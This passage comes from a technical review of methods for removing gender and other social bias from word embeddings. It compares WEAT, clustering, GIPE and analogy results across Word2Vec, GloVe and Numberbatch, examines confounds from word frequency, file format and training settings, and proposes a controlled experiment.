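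The answers fit this explanation. The debiased spaCy vectors gave "unemployed" for ten of the 15 rich–poor analogies, and the debiased GPT-2 vectors gave "uncle" for every man–woman analogy. Both words are in the word pairs that Dwyer and colleagues used for debiasing. The same formula would favour such words in any embedding, so the agreement among all six embeddings is weaker evidence than it seems.

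Dwyer and colleagues' WEAT results also depend on the word lists. They write that debiasing was generally reliable at removing the stereotypes WEAT had detected. In GloVe and Word2Vec, this holds for the tests whose attribute words do not also appear in the debiasing pairs for the same characteristic.

| Test | Words in both lists | GloVe | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity and risk | None | 1.06 → −0.01 | 0.77 → 0.04 |
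| Socioeconomic background and education | None | 0.87 → 0.17 | 1.06 → −0.07 |
| Gender and work or family | None | −0.55 → −0.04 | −0.57 → −0.01 |
| Age and responsibility | mature, immature | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic background and wealth | rich, poor, renter and others | 1.49 → 0.76 | 1.38 → 0.79 |
| Disability and health | healthy, unfit, unwell and others | −1.75 → −1.95 | −1.77 → −1.96 |

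Equalized words still differ along the bias direction, so using them as both targets and attributes produces a large effect regardless of what the embedding has learned. The close agreement between GloVe and Word2Vec in the last three rows is therefore due at least as much to the word lists as to the embeddings.

Dwyer and colleagues report no significant link between men and work or between women and family, but their negative scores for gender need a different reading. Their list of pairs puts the female word first in almost every case. If they used that order in the test, the score of −0.57 means that female words lean towards family, which is the expected stereotype. Reversing the order would change the one-sided p-value from 0.996 to about 0.004. The same reading would also explain the disability scores, which would otherwise mean that words for disability are closer to "healthy" than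 words for ability are.

Finally, Dwyer and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a word's debiased vector which side of the original bias direction the word had been on. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The classifier was right for 92 per cent of the test words for gender in GloVe, and for more than 77 per cent for every characteristic in every embedding.

### Which results repeat

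In the table below, "direction" means the score moved the same way in every embedding, "size" means it moved by a similar amount, and "ranking" means the methods came out in the same order.

| Result | Direction | Size | Ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias after removing the first component (Kresin and colleagues) | Yes, probably by algebra | Yes, probably by algebra | One method |
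| WEAT after removing more components (Kresin and colleagues) | No | No | One method |
| Career–family WEAT with first names (Karve and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, conceptors first |
| Math–arts WEAT with first names (Karve and colleagues) | No, hard debiasing reversed it in two of three | No | No |
| Average WEAT with gendered terms (Fersini and colleagues) | Yes | Yes for hard debiasing, partly by algebra | Yes, hard debiasing first |
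| Correct SemBias answers (Fersini and colleagues) | Yes, fewer | No | No |
| Career–family RNSB after hard debiasing (Fersini and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Math–arts and science–arts WEAT, dictionary method (Kaneko and Bollegala) | No, higher in one GloVe file | No | One method |
| WordSim-353, dictionary method (Kaneko and Bollegala) | No, lower in Word2Vec | No | One method |
| Science–art WEAT (Lauscher and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
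| Clustering of science and art words (Lauscher and colleagues) | Yes for projection | Roughly, for projection | Yes, projection first |
| Biased analogies after six rounds of hard debiasing (Dwyer and colleagues) | Yes, more | No | One method |

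## Can neighbourhoods stay intact and the bias be gone?

A method can remove bias and keep neighbourhoods intact only if the bias lies in how close words are to "he" and "she". If the bias lies in which neutral words are close to each other, such as "nurse" and "housekeeper", the method has to change neighbourhoods to remove it, and that change lowers coherence scores.

Kocadag and colleagues report ECT scores above 0.997 for compound identities in all three families. If the test compares rankings before and after debiasing, as they describe it, a perfect score means that the stereotype's order is unchanged. The group closest to "friendly" before debiasing would still be the closest afterwards, although the gaps between groups may have shrunk. The neighbour stability score of Kresin and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it counts every lost neighbour as damage.

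### Words that still cluster by gender

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that removing a gender direction mostly hides bias, because most pairs of words stay about as similar as before. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60 and each has a component of −0.3 along the gender direction. Linear projection lowers their cosine only to 0.56. If "nurse" has a cosine of 0.30 with "engineer", whose component is 0.3, that cosine rises to 0.43, so "nurse" is still closer to "receptionist".

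They tested two debiased embeddings, and Numberbatch was not one of them. The first was the Google News Word2Vec file after hard debiasing. The second was GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2018 to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by their position along he − she in the untreated vectors. They then ran three tests:

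- **Clustering:** An algorithm called k-means splits the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without seeing the labels.
- **Classification:** A classifier learns the labels of 1,000 strongly biased words from their vectors, then predicts the labels of 4,000 others.
- **Neighbours:** For each word, they count how many of its nearest neighbours originally leaned male, and correlate that number with the word's own original bias.

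| Test | Word2Vec, before → after | GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on the first two tests. "Nurse" is no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

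Some of these words probably group together because they share a topic. The male words in the Word2Vec test include "rookie", "training_camp" and "teammates", and the female words include "bra", "sew" and "diets". Sports words belong together whatever their link to men, so a perfect method would not scatter them. Gonen and Goldberg are concerned because software can exploit such groups. A program that screens job applications could learn to favour men based on stereotyped words in their CVs, even if it is never given a gendered word.

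### Repeat tests in Word2Vec and GloVe

*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the clustering test in both families. Its own method first removes a direction related to word frequency, then applies hard debiasing. The table shows how well the clusters match gender, again for 500 words of each kind.

| Embedding | Untreated | Hard debiasing | Double-hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
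| Word2Vec | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |

Clusters remain after hard debiasing in both, but the 74.3 per cent for Word2Vec is far below Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5 per cent. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to length 1. The near-chance scores for their own method also call for some caution, because Wang and colleagues chose which direction to remove by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest clustering score.

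Other associations can also remain when clustering is low. In Word2Vec, the career–family WEAT effect with first names fell only from 1.89 to 1.73 after double-hard debiasing. After ordinary hard debiasing, the math–arts effect with names was still 1.57, and Gonen and Goldberg also found a significant association. Karve and colleagues found that the association reversed, but their effect before debiasing was 1.00, compared with 1.82 for Wang and colleagues, so the two tests evidently used different words or vectors.

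In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), hard debiasing left clustering accuracy at 99.9 or 100 per cent in three Dutch embeddings. In a Dutch fastText embedding, accuracy was 61.1 per cent before debiasing and 60.5 per cent after. K-means finds the largest split among the words, which may not be gender, so a low score does not prove that the bias is gone.

### Changing the training text

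Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, edited the text instead of the vectors. Earlier researchers had added a second copy of the text with words such as "man" and "woman" swapped. Hall Maudslay and colleagues avoided this duplication by swapping the words in a random half of the documents. They also swapped first names, after matching each of 2,500 male names with a female name that was about as common and as specific to one gender.

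Swapping words and names made gender clusters less pure in Word2Vec vectors trained on Gigaword (newswire) and Wikipedia. The clusters were formed from the 1,000 most biased words and scored by V-measure, which is 1 when clusters match gender exactly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The score fell by 58 per cent on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39 per cent on Wikipedia, to 0.609, an average reduction of 49 per cent.

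That sounds like much more progress than Gonen and Goldberg found with hard debiasing, but V-measure and accuracy are different scales. If the two clusters are equally large and a share $e$ of the words in each is misplaced,

$$V=1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

A V-measure of 0.420 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 86 per cent, and 0.609 to about 92 per cent. Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5 per cent would be a V-measure of 0.62, though the comparison is rough because Hall Maudslay and colleagues compressed the vectors to two dimensions before clustering. The clusters evidently still matched gender most of the time, and a classifier could recover the former bias of 88.9 per cent of the words on Wikipedia.

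In this experiment, swapping words and names clearly broke up clusters better than hard debiasing did. Hard debiasing with the same names as extra pairs lowered cluster purity by only 11 per cent on Gigaword and 1 per cent on Wikipedia. WEAT scores ranked the two methods in the opposite order. On Wikipedia, hard debiasing with names cut the career–family effect from 1.88 to 0.85, while swapping words and names cut it only to 1.65. Choosing by WEAT alone would therefore have meant choosing hard debiasing, which left the Wikipedia clusters almost unchanged.

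Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not test GloVe or Numberbatch. Their method needs the training text, so a researcher can't apply it to downloaded vectors. Using it for Numberbatch would require retraining the text-based vectors and rebuilding Numberbatch. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) supports the emphasis on names but does not repeat the experiment. Masking stereotypically male and female names reduced the clustering of professions slightly more than removing gendered words did, but neither separated gender from the professions.

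### Pushing stereotyped neighbours apart

*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure of undue closeness, the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate, or GIPE. For each word, the method calculates the share of its 100 nearest neighbours whose similarity to it falls by more than a threshold, such as 5 per cent, when the gender direction is removed. The similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" in the example above falls by 6.6 per cent, so they would count as unduly close. GIPE averages these shares over all words, with more weight on words that are undue neighbours of many others.

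Their method, RAN-Debias, finds a new vector for each word by minimizing

$$F=\tfrac18F_r+\tfrac68F_a+\tfrac18F_n$$

Here $F_r$ is the average absolute cosine similarity between the word and its undue neighbours, $F_a$ grows as the word moves away from its original vector, and $F_n$ is the absolute cosine similarity between the word and the gender direction. The large weight on $F_a$ protects the word's meaning.

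In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, GIPE at the 5 per cent threshold was 0.038 before debiasing, 0.015 after hard debiasing and 0.006 after RAN-Debias. The low score for RAN-Debias is weak evidence of success, because the method pushes away nearly the same neighbours that GIPE counts. Both also depend on the gender direction, so two words that share a stereotype outside that direction would not count as unduly close. Gonen and Goldberg described exactly this kind of bias. Kumar and colleagues write that they obtained similar results with Word2Vec, but they give no figures, and they did not test Numberbatch.

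*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) retested RAN-Debias on GloVe but not on Word2Vec. The comparison also includes iterative nullspace projection, which trains a classifier to detect gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. The last column gives the share of SemBias analogy questions answered correctly.

| Embedding | Method | V-measure | Classifier accuracy | GIPE, 3% threshold | SemBias, correct |
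|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | None | 0.933 | 99.2% | 0.021 | 83.0% |
| Word2Vec | Hard debiasing | 0.440 | 88.7% | 0.014 | 75.9% |
| GloVe | None | 0.984 | 100% | 0.115 | 80.2% |
| GloVe | Hard debiasing | 0.302 | 92.7% | 0.070 | 78.6% |
| GloVe | RAN-Debias | 0.419 | 95.1% | 0.040 | 92.7% |
| GloVe | Nullspace projection | 0.015 | 66.0% | 0.080 | 19.8% |

RAN-Debias has the lowest GIPE of the methods tested on GloVe, but it leaves words more clustered by gender than hard debiasing does, and a classifier recovers their former bias more often. Nullspace projection almost eliminates the clusters, but it also makes "he" and "she" nearly identical, and its SemBias score is below the 25 per cent expected from random choice.

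Hard debiasing lowered the V-measure by 53 per cent in Word2Vec and 69 per cent in GloVe. Wang and colleagues also found that it broke up clusters more in GloVe, but both tests used GloVe vectors from the same Wikipedia text, so the larger effect may not hold for GloVe in general. GIPE is useful only for comparing embeddings within a family, since untreated Word2Vec scores lower than GloVe does after any of these methods.

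*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) measured stereotypes between neutral words directly. In GloVe, adjectives stereotypically used to describe women, such as "beautiful", were on average 0.069 closer to female words than to male ones, and hard debiasing reduced that gap to zero. The same adjectives were 0.064 closer to occupations such as "nurse" than to occupations such as "doctor", and hard debiasing reduced this gap only to 0.047. RAN-Debias reduced it to 0.040 and nullspace projection to 0.017.

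Dawkins also tested a program that works out whom "they" refers to in sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". With untreated GloVe vectors, its accuracy was 17.4 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype. The gap was 14.3 points after hard debiasing and 10.2 after RAN-Debias, but it grew to 22.4 after nullspace projection, the method that removes clusters best. The program also used contextual vectors that Dawkins left unchanged, so some of the gap may come from those.

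### Which changes are wanted?

Debiasing should remove neighbours that are close to a word only because of a stereotype, and keep those that are close because of their meaning. Kumar and colleagues sorted the neighbours of "captain", "nurse", "socialite" and "farmer" into these two groups. For "nurse", the unwanted neighbours are "woman", "mother", "housekeeper" and "girlfriend", and the wanted ones are "nurses", "midwife", "nursing" and "practitioner". Their published ranks show how many of the 32 neighbours are still among the 100 nearest after debiasing.

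| Neighbours still among the 100 nearest | GloVe | Hard debiasing | RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, out of 16 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| Wanted, out of 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Share of all 32 kept | 100% | 97% | 72% |

A score that counts every lost neighbour as damage would rank RAN-Debias last, although all nine neighbours it lost were unwanted. These are only a few examples that the method's own designers chose, but they show how a coherence score can reverse the ranking of two methods.

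Other cases are harder to judge. Kumar and colleagues class "heiress" as an unwanted neighbour of "socialite", though the words are also related in meaning. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" may each be linked with men but also be close to each other for a good reason. Bolukbasi and colleagues report a clearer improvement. After hard debiasing, the words most strongly associated with "softball" included "infielder" and "major leaguer", but they acknowledge that no ground truth exists for this indirect kind of bias.

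Debiasing can also cause damage outside neighbourhoods. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies that debiasing should preserve, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". After the best version of hard debiasing, the error rate rose from 8.7 to 18.8 per cent on Wikipedia and from 9.3 to 27.1 per cent on Gigaword. In *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020), a method that targets gender clusters in GloVe lowered accuracy on film reviews from 80.9 to 68.5 per cent.

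To tell whether debiasing has improved or damaged an embedding, a researcher needs two measurements in each embedding family, taken before and after debiasing. The first is the share of a word's nominally neutral neighbours that are biased in the same direction as the word. The second is the share of desirable neighbours, from a list agreed beforehand, that the word keeps. If the first falls and the second holds steady, the method has removed stereotyped associations without harming meaning. If both hold steady, it has changed little, and if both fall, it has removed meaning along with bias.

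Wang and colleagues come closest to removing the bias while keeping neighbourhoods intact in Word2Vec and GloVe. Their method brought clustering near chance, while accuracy on the Google analogies fell by only 0.4 points in each. But those analogies mostly test general relations between words rather than whether words keep their particular neighbours.

Numberbatch's makers have neutralized gender in every release since 17.04, so labelling words by their gender component in a recent release would sort them by whatever the correction left behind. For Numberbatch, the labels should come from release 17.02, which was not debiased, or from human judgments.

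## Do the differences come from the data, the training method or the files?

Comparing the three downloaded files cannot show which factor causes the differences, because the files differ in training text, training method and format all at once. Experiments that change one factor at a time show that each can alter a bias score, and that the effect of the text can depend on the training method.

Kocadag and colleagues nevertheless attribute the differences in their analogy scores more to "the underlying embedding architecture" than to how they combined the words. They suggest that Word2Vec scores low because it learns from local co-occurrence. But GloVe also uses counts from a window of nearby words, and its EQT score on compound identities was about four times Word2Vec's.

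### What differs between the files

| Property | Word2Vec, Google News | GloVe, Common Crawl | Numberbatch 19.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 100 billion words of news | 42 or 840 billion words of web pages | The other two families' vectors, subtitles and a knowledge graph |
| Method | Prediction within a window | Weighted fit to log counts | Merger of finished vectors |
| Word forms | Capitals and joined phrases | Lowercase in one file, capitals in the other | Terms from the graph, including short phrases |
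| Vector length | Varies | Varies | 1 |
| Mean subtracted | No | No | In an early release, unclear for 19.08 |
| Debiased before release | No | No | Yes |

Each family has several features that the other two lack, and any of them could explain an unusual score. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) plotted gender bias in the Google News vectors and in a downloaded GloVe file. They warn that neither axis is comparable between the two plots, because the text, vocabulary and training all differ.

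*Comparative Analysis of Word Embeddings for Capturing Word Similarities* (Toshevska, Stojanovska and Kalajdjieski, 2020) describes release 19.08 of Numberbatch as a combination of Word2Vec, GloVe and structured knowledge, but does not mention its debiasing step. A reader relying on that description would not know about the step and would attribute any low bias score to the data.

### Extra word forms can change an analogy score

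An analogy program searches the whole vocabulary of a file, apart from the words in the question. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), give the usual rule. For "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to", the answer is the word $x$ with the highest value of

$$\cos(x,a^*)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,b)$$

The table applies this rule to "man is to woman as engineer is to", with invented cosines.

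| Candidate | Cosine with "woman" | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "engineer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| engineers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| nurse | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In a lowercased file, the answer is "engineers", which EQT accepts as a plural. If the file also contains "Engineer", that becomes the answer, and it counts as wrong unless the scoring program ignores capitals. The vectors of the other words have not changed, and "nurse" is no closer to being chosen. If this happened to half of the questions that would otherwise be marked correct, the file's EQT score would fall from, say, 20 per cent to 10 per cent with no change in meaning or bias.

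Scores can also depend on whether a program skips the question words when it searches for an answer. Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) also accept the profession itself as a correct answer in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, an earlier version of their 2023 paper. A program that skips the question words can never return the profession, so two programs could give the same file very different scores.

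Word forms affect bias scores as well as analogies. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that gender bias measures depend heavily on whether a word is singular or plural, and on which gendered pair the researcher uses. Kocadag and colleagues replaced or dropped test words that were missing from a file, but this leaves extra candidates in the analogy search. A simple check would be to rerun the analogies with every family restricted to the same lowercased words.

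### Settings can matter more than the objective

Levy and colleagues trained 672 sets of vectors on the same text, the 1.5 billion words of the August 2013 English Wikipedia. They used four methods, including GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling, and varied settings such as window size and the number of negative samples. The table shows the share of Google analogy questions that skip-gram and GloVe answered correctly. Levy and colleagues tuned the settings on one half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

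| Settings and text | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic settings, window of 2 | 53.0% | 44.2% |
| Tuned, window of 5 | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Tuned, window of 10 | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Tuned, window of 10, text seven times as large | 73.9% | 73.2% |

On general analogies, skip-gram leads GloVe by 8.8 points with basic settings, but GloVe leads by 0.8 after tuning. The larger text added 4.5 points for skip-gram and 3.0 for GloVe, much less than the change of settings did, although Levy and colleagues tried fewer settings on that text. These results don't measure bias directly, but they make it doubtful that the training objective alone explains a fourfold gap in EQT between two downloaded files.

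There is also a mathematical reason to expect similar results. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs near word $c$, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ their totals, and $|D|$ the number of all observed pairs. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}$$

The skip-gram objective with $k$ negative samples is optimal when the dot product of the word and context vectors equals $\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$. GloVe fits the dot product to $\log\#(w,c)-b_w-b_c$. If $b_w$ were $\log\#(w)$ and $b_c$ were $\log\#(c)$, this would equal $\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log|D|$, so both methods would fit PMI shifted by a constant. But GloVe learns $b_w$ and $b_c$ during training and leaves out pairs that never occur together.

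This argument applies less well to the Google News file, which Google probably trained with continuous bag of words. Levy and colleagues note that this method cannot easily be described as fitting a table of word pairs.

One setting could affect bias directly. GloVe's designers proposed adding each word's context vector $c$ to its word vector $w$, while Word2Vec's standard output is the word vector alone. If $w$ and $c$ have length 1 and are at right angles for each word, the cosine between the summed vectors of words $x$ and $y$ is

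$$\tfrac12\big(w_x\cdot w_y+c_x\cdot c_y+w_x\cdot c_y+c_x\cdot w_y\big)$$

The first two terms measure whether the words appear in similar contexts, and the last two whether they appear near each other. Suppose that for "nurse" and "she" the first two terms are 0.4 each and the last two 0.2 each, and that for "nurse" and "he" they are 0.3 each and 0.1 each. Word vectors alone give cosines of 0.4 and 0.3, a gap of 0.1. The summed vectors give 0.6 and 0.4, which doubles the gap. A researcher could easily mistake the larger gap for an effect of GloVe's objective.

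### One text with several methods, one method with several texts

In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) measured bias while holding either the training text or the training method fixed. The table shows WEAT effect sizes, where the first three columns share a text and the last three share a method.

| Test | Word2Vec (bag of words), Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | GloVe, Wikipedia | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, tweets |
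|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American and African American names, pleasantness | −0.28 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Math and arts, male and female words | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.1 | −0.2 (n.s.) |
| Older and younger people's names, pleasantness | 0.09 (n.s.) | −0.61 (n.s.) | 1.17 | 1.3 | 0.8 (n.s.) |

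Here "n.s." means not statistically significant. For the names of European Americans and African Americans, the method matters far more than the text. GloVe vectors show a large effect with all three training texts, while vectors from the other two methods show none when trained on Wikipedia. For mathematics and the arts, the three methods agree when trained on Wikipedia, but the effect disappears in GloVe vectors trained on tweets. So whether the data or the method matters more can depend on the stereotype.

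Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may be less prone to some biases because it also learns from parts of words. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Word2Vec does not use parts of words and shows no significant racial bias in this test either. The paper does not report the training settings, which could also have differed between methods.

The fourth method Lauscher and Glavaš tested, Dict2vec, learns from Wikipedia and dictionary definitions, yet its effect sizes were 1.48 for mathematics and 1.30 for science, at least as high as those of fastText. They think the definitions spread existing biases to related words. These effect sizes weaken the idea that Numberbatch scores low on some measures because its graph contains curated knowledge.

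Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, applied one method to many more texts, training separate skip-gram vectors on English-language tweets from 2018 for 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). They measured how strongly each embedding associated themed lists of words with women rather than men, then compared the results with official statistics. In US regions where words such as "dangerous" and "scary" were more associated with women, women earned less relative to men, and the word scores accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the pay gap. Lists of random words accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variation in any statistic.

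The method was the same for every region, so it cannot explain why regions differ. The differences must come from the tweets, including how many there were, or from chance in training. The number of tweets per country ranged from 98,000 to a cap of 10 million.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four methods on the same regional tweets.

| Words and statistic | Skip-gram | Bag of words | GloVe | fastText |
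|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat words, pay gap | 61% | 37% | 30% | 38% |
| Crime words, women in state legislatures | 49% | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| Science and technology words, women's maths and computing degrees | 30% | 28% | 30% | 26% |

Each cell shows the share of variation that the word scores account for. The regional pattern appears with all four methods, but its strength sometimes differs greatly between them. The comparison favours skip-gram because these three pairings had already given its strongest results for each statistic. The percentages are also generally too high, because Friedman and colleagues used the same regions to choose which words to keep and to calculate the fit.

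### How much do the scores vary between training runs?

Training starts from random numbers, so the same method and text give slightly different vectors each time. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained both skip-gram and GloVe on each of three texts, using 32 random seeds, which gave 192 embeddings. The texts were a Reddit science forum, a Reddit history forum and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

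Most words had fairly stable gender bias scores across random seeds. Rare words were less reliable. The share of words with poor reliability was about ten times as high in the full Wikipedia vocabulary as among 10,000 common words. The training method accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in reliability, and the text for only 1 per cent. The training method also accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in agreement between three ways of scoring bias, and the text for 3 per cent.

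These percentages describe how consistent bias scores are, not how high they are. They also combine the effects of the training objective and its settings, because Du and colleagues used each program's usual values. Skip-gram used a window of 5 words and 5 passes through the text, while GloVe used a window of 15 words and 15 passes. Du and colleagues caution that their results do not show which method is inherently more reliable.

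Some debiasing experiments described earlier also held one factor fixed. Lauscher and colleagues' alignment method worked far better in fastText than in GloVe when both were trained on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that hard debiasing with names broke up gender clusters more in Word2Vec embeddings trained on newswire than in those trained on Wikipedia. Both the training method and the training text can therefore affect debiasing, although neither comparison shows how much of the difference would remain across several random seeds.

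### Word frequency mixes data and method

Valentini and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe on the 2021 English Wikipedia and measured each word's average similarity to eight female words minus its average similarity to eight male words. In both embeddings, frequent words tended to be more similar to the male words. In GloVe, rare words tended to be more similar to the female words.

To test whether these patterns reflected real stereotypes, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five times and trained again. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, so the shuffled text contains no stereotypes. The same patterns still appeared, and they conclude that the measure picks up the difference in frequency between male and female words. In their text, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

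Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of "he" directly. They deleted random sentences containing it until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, then trained new vectors each time. The effect depended on the method:

- In skip-gram, only frequent words changed much, becoming more female as "he" became rarer.
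- In fastText, words of every frequency became more female, until all of them leaned that way on average.
- In GloVe, frequent words moved towards "she", by then the more common pronoun, and rare words moved towards "he". With "he" rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess".

Word frequency is a property of the text, but how it distorts the embeddings depends on the training method. The direction from "she" to "he" may therefore contain a frequency difference as well as gender, in proportions that vary between embedding families. Debiasing by removing that direction could then remove different information from each family.

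Word frequency might also explain part of the racial bias that Lauscher and Glavaš measured in GloVe. In the 2022 experiment, GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia were more similar for words of similar frequency. If African American names and unpleasant words are both relatively rare in a text, GloVe could place them closer together for that reason alone. Shuffling the text could test this guess.

### Did extra training make the three families more alike?

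Kocadag and colleagues loaded all three families with Gensim and trained them further on WikiText-103. They call this "light adaptation" to harmonize the vocabularies, but they do not state the objective, the number of passes or the learning rate. They probably used Word2Vec's objective for all three, because Gensim has a training routine for Word2Vec, while Du and colleagues and Valentini and colleagues used the separate Stanford program to train GloVe.

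If so, the test did not compare three pure training methods. It compared three starting points, each followed by some Word2Vec training on the same text. How far this blurred the contrast depends on the amount of training. For a word $I$ seen near a word $O$, the observed pair changes the word's vector by

$$\Delta v_I=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(v'_O\cdot v_I)\big)\,v'_O$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v'_O$ the context vector of the neighbour. The downloaded files contain one vector per word and no separate context vectors, so the program has to create new ones. If these start at zero, the first updates leave the word vectors where they are and change only the context vectors. A short run would therefore keep each family close to its original form. A very long run would pull all three towards the same target, the PMI values of WikiText-103.

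The large EQT gap between Word2Vec and Numberbatch suggests that the extra training did not make the families identical, but it could still have changed them unevenly. Only words that occur in WikiText-103 receive updates, and common ones receive the most. Numberbatch's vectors would no longer all have length 1, and training on ordinary text could restore some associations that Numberbatch's makers had removed.

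The step could also have made the analogy test fairer. If Kocadag and colleagues took the vocabulary from WikiText-103 and loaded the old vectors into it, all three families would have had much the same words to choose from. Comparing scores for the original files with scores after the extra training would show how much the step mattered.

### A design that would separate the causes

Changing one factor at a time is not enough. Suppose a debiasing method lowers a bias score by the following invented amounts.

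| Method | News | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 60% | 60% |
| GloVe | 60% | 90% |

Word2Vec trained on news and GloVe trained on web pages, the pair that researchers usually download, differ by 30 points. Word2Vec trained on news doesn't differ from Word2Vec trained on web pages or from GloVe trained on news. Only the full table shows that the 30-point difference requires changing both the text and the method.

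A controlled experiment would therefore train every objective on every text:

1. Take three texts of equal size, such as news, Wikipedia and web pages, and convert them to lowercase without joined phrases. Keep only words that are reasonably common in all three.
2. Train skip-gram, continuous bag of words and GloVe on each text, with ten random seeds. This gives 90 embeddings.
3. Use the same number of dimensions, the same window and the same weights within it. By default, a neighbour three places away counts as 1/3 of an occurrence in GloVe and 3/5 in Word2Vec with a window of 5. Save GloVe and skip-gram vectors both with and without the context vectors added.
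4. Test every embedding as trained, and again after subtracting the mean and rescaling each vector to length 1.
5. Build Numberbatch from the matching skip-gram and GloVe vectors in four versions: with and without the graph, and with and without its own debiasing. Three texts and ten seeds give 120 further embeddings.
6. Apply each debiasing method with the same word pairs, and measure bias, neighbours and analogies before and after.

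For each debiasing method, the change in a score, $R$, can then be split into parts:

$$R_{mts}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_t+\gamma_{mt}+\varepsilon_{mts}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the effect of training method $m$, $\beta_t$ the effect of text $t$, $\gamma_{mt}$ the extra effect of that combination, and $\varepsilon_{mts}$ the variation between seeds $s$. If $\alpha_m$, $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_{mt}$ are no larger than the variation between seeds, the debiasing result holds across the methods and texts tested. Comparing the four Numberbatch builds would separate the effect of the graph from that of the earlier debiasing.

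The experiment should also include the random-direction control described earlier. Another control would be to train embeddings on shuffled text and measure how much "bias" a debiasing method appears to remove where none exists.

The experiment is large but affordable on modest texts. Du and colleagues needed about 500 hours of processor time to train their 192 embeddings.
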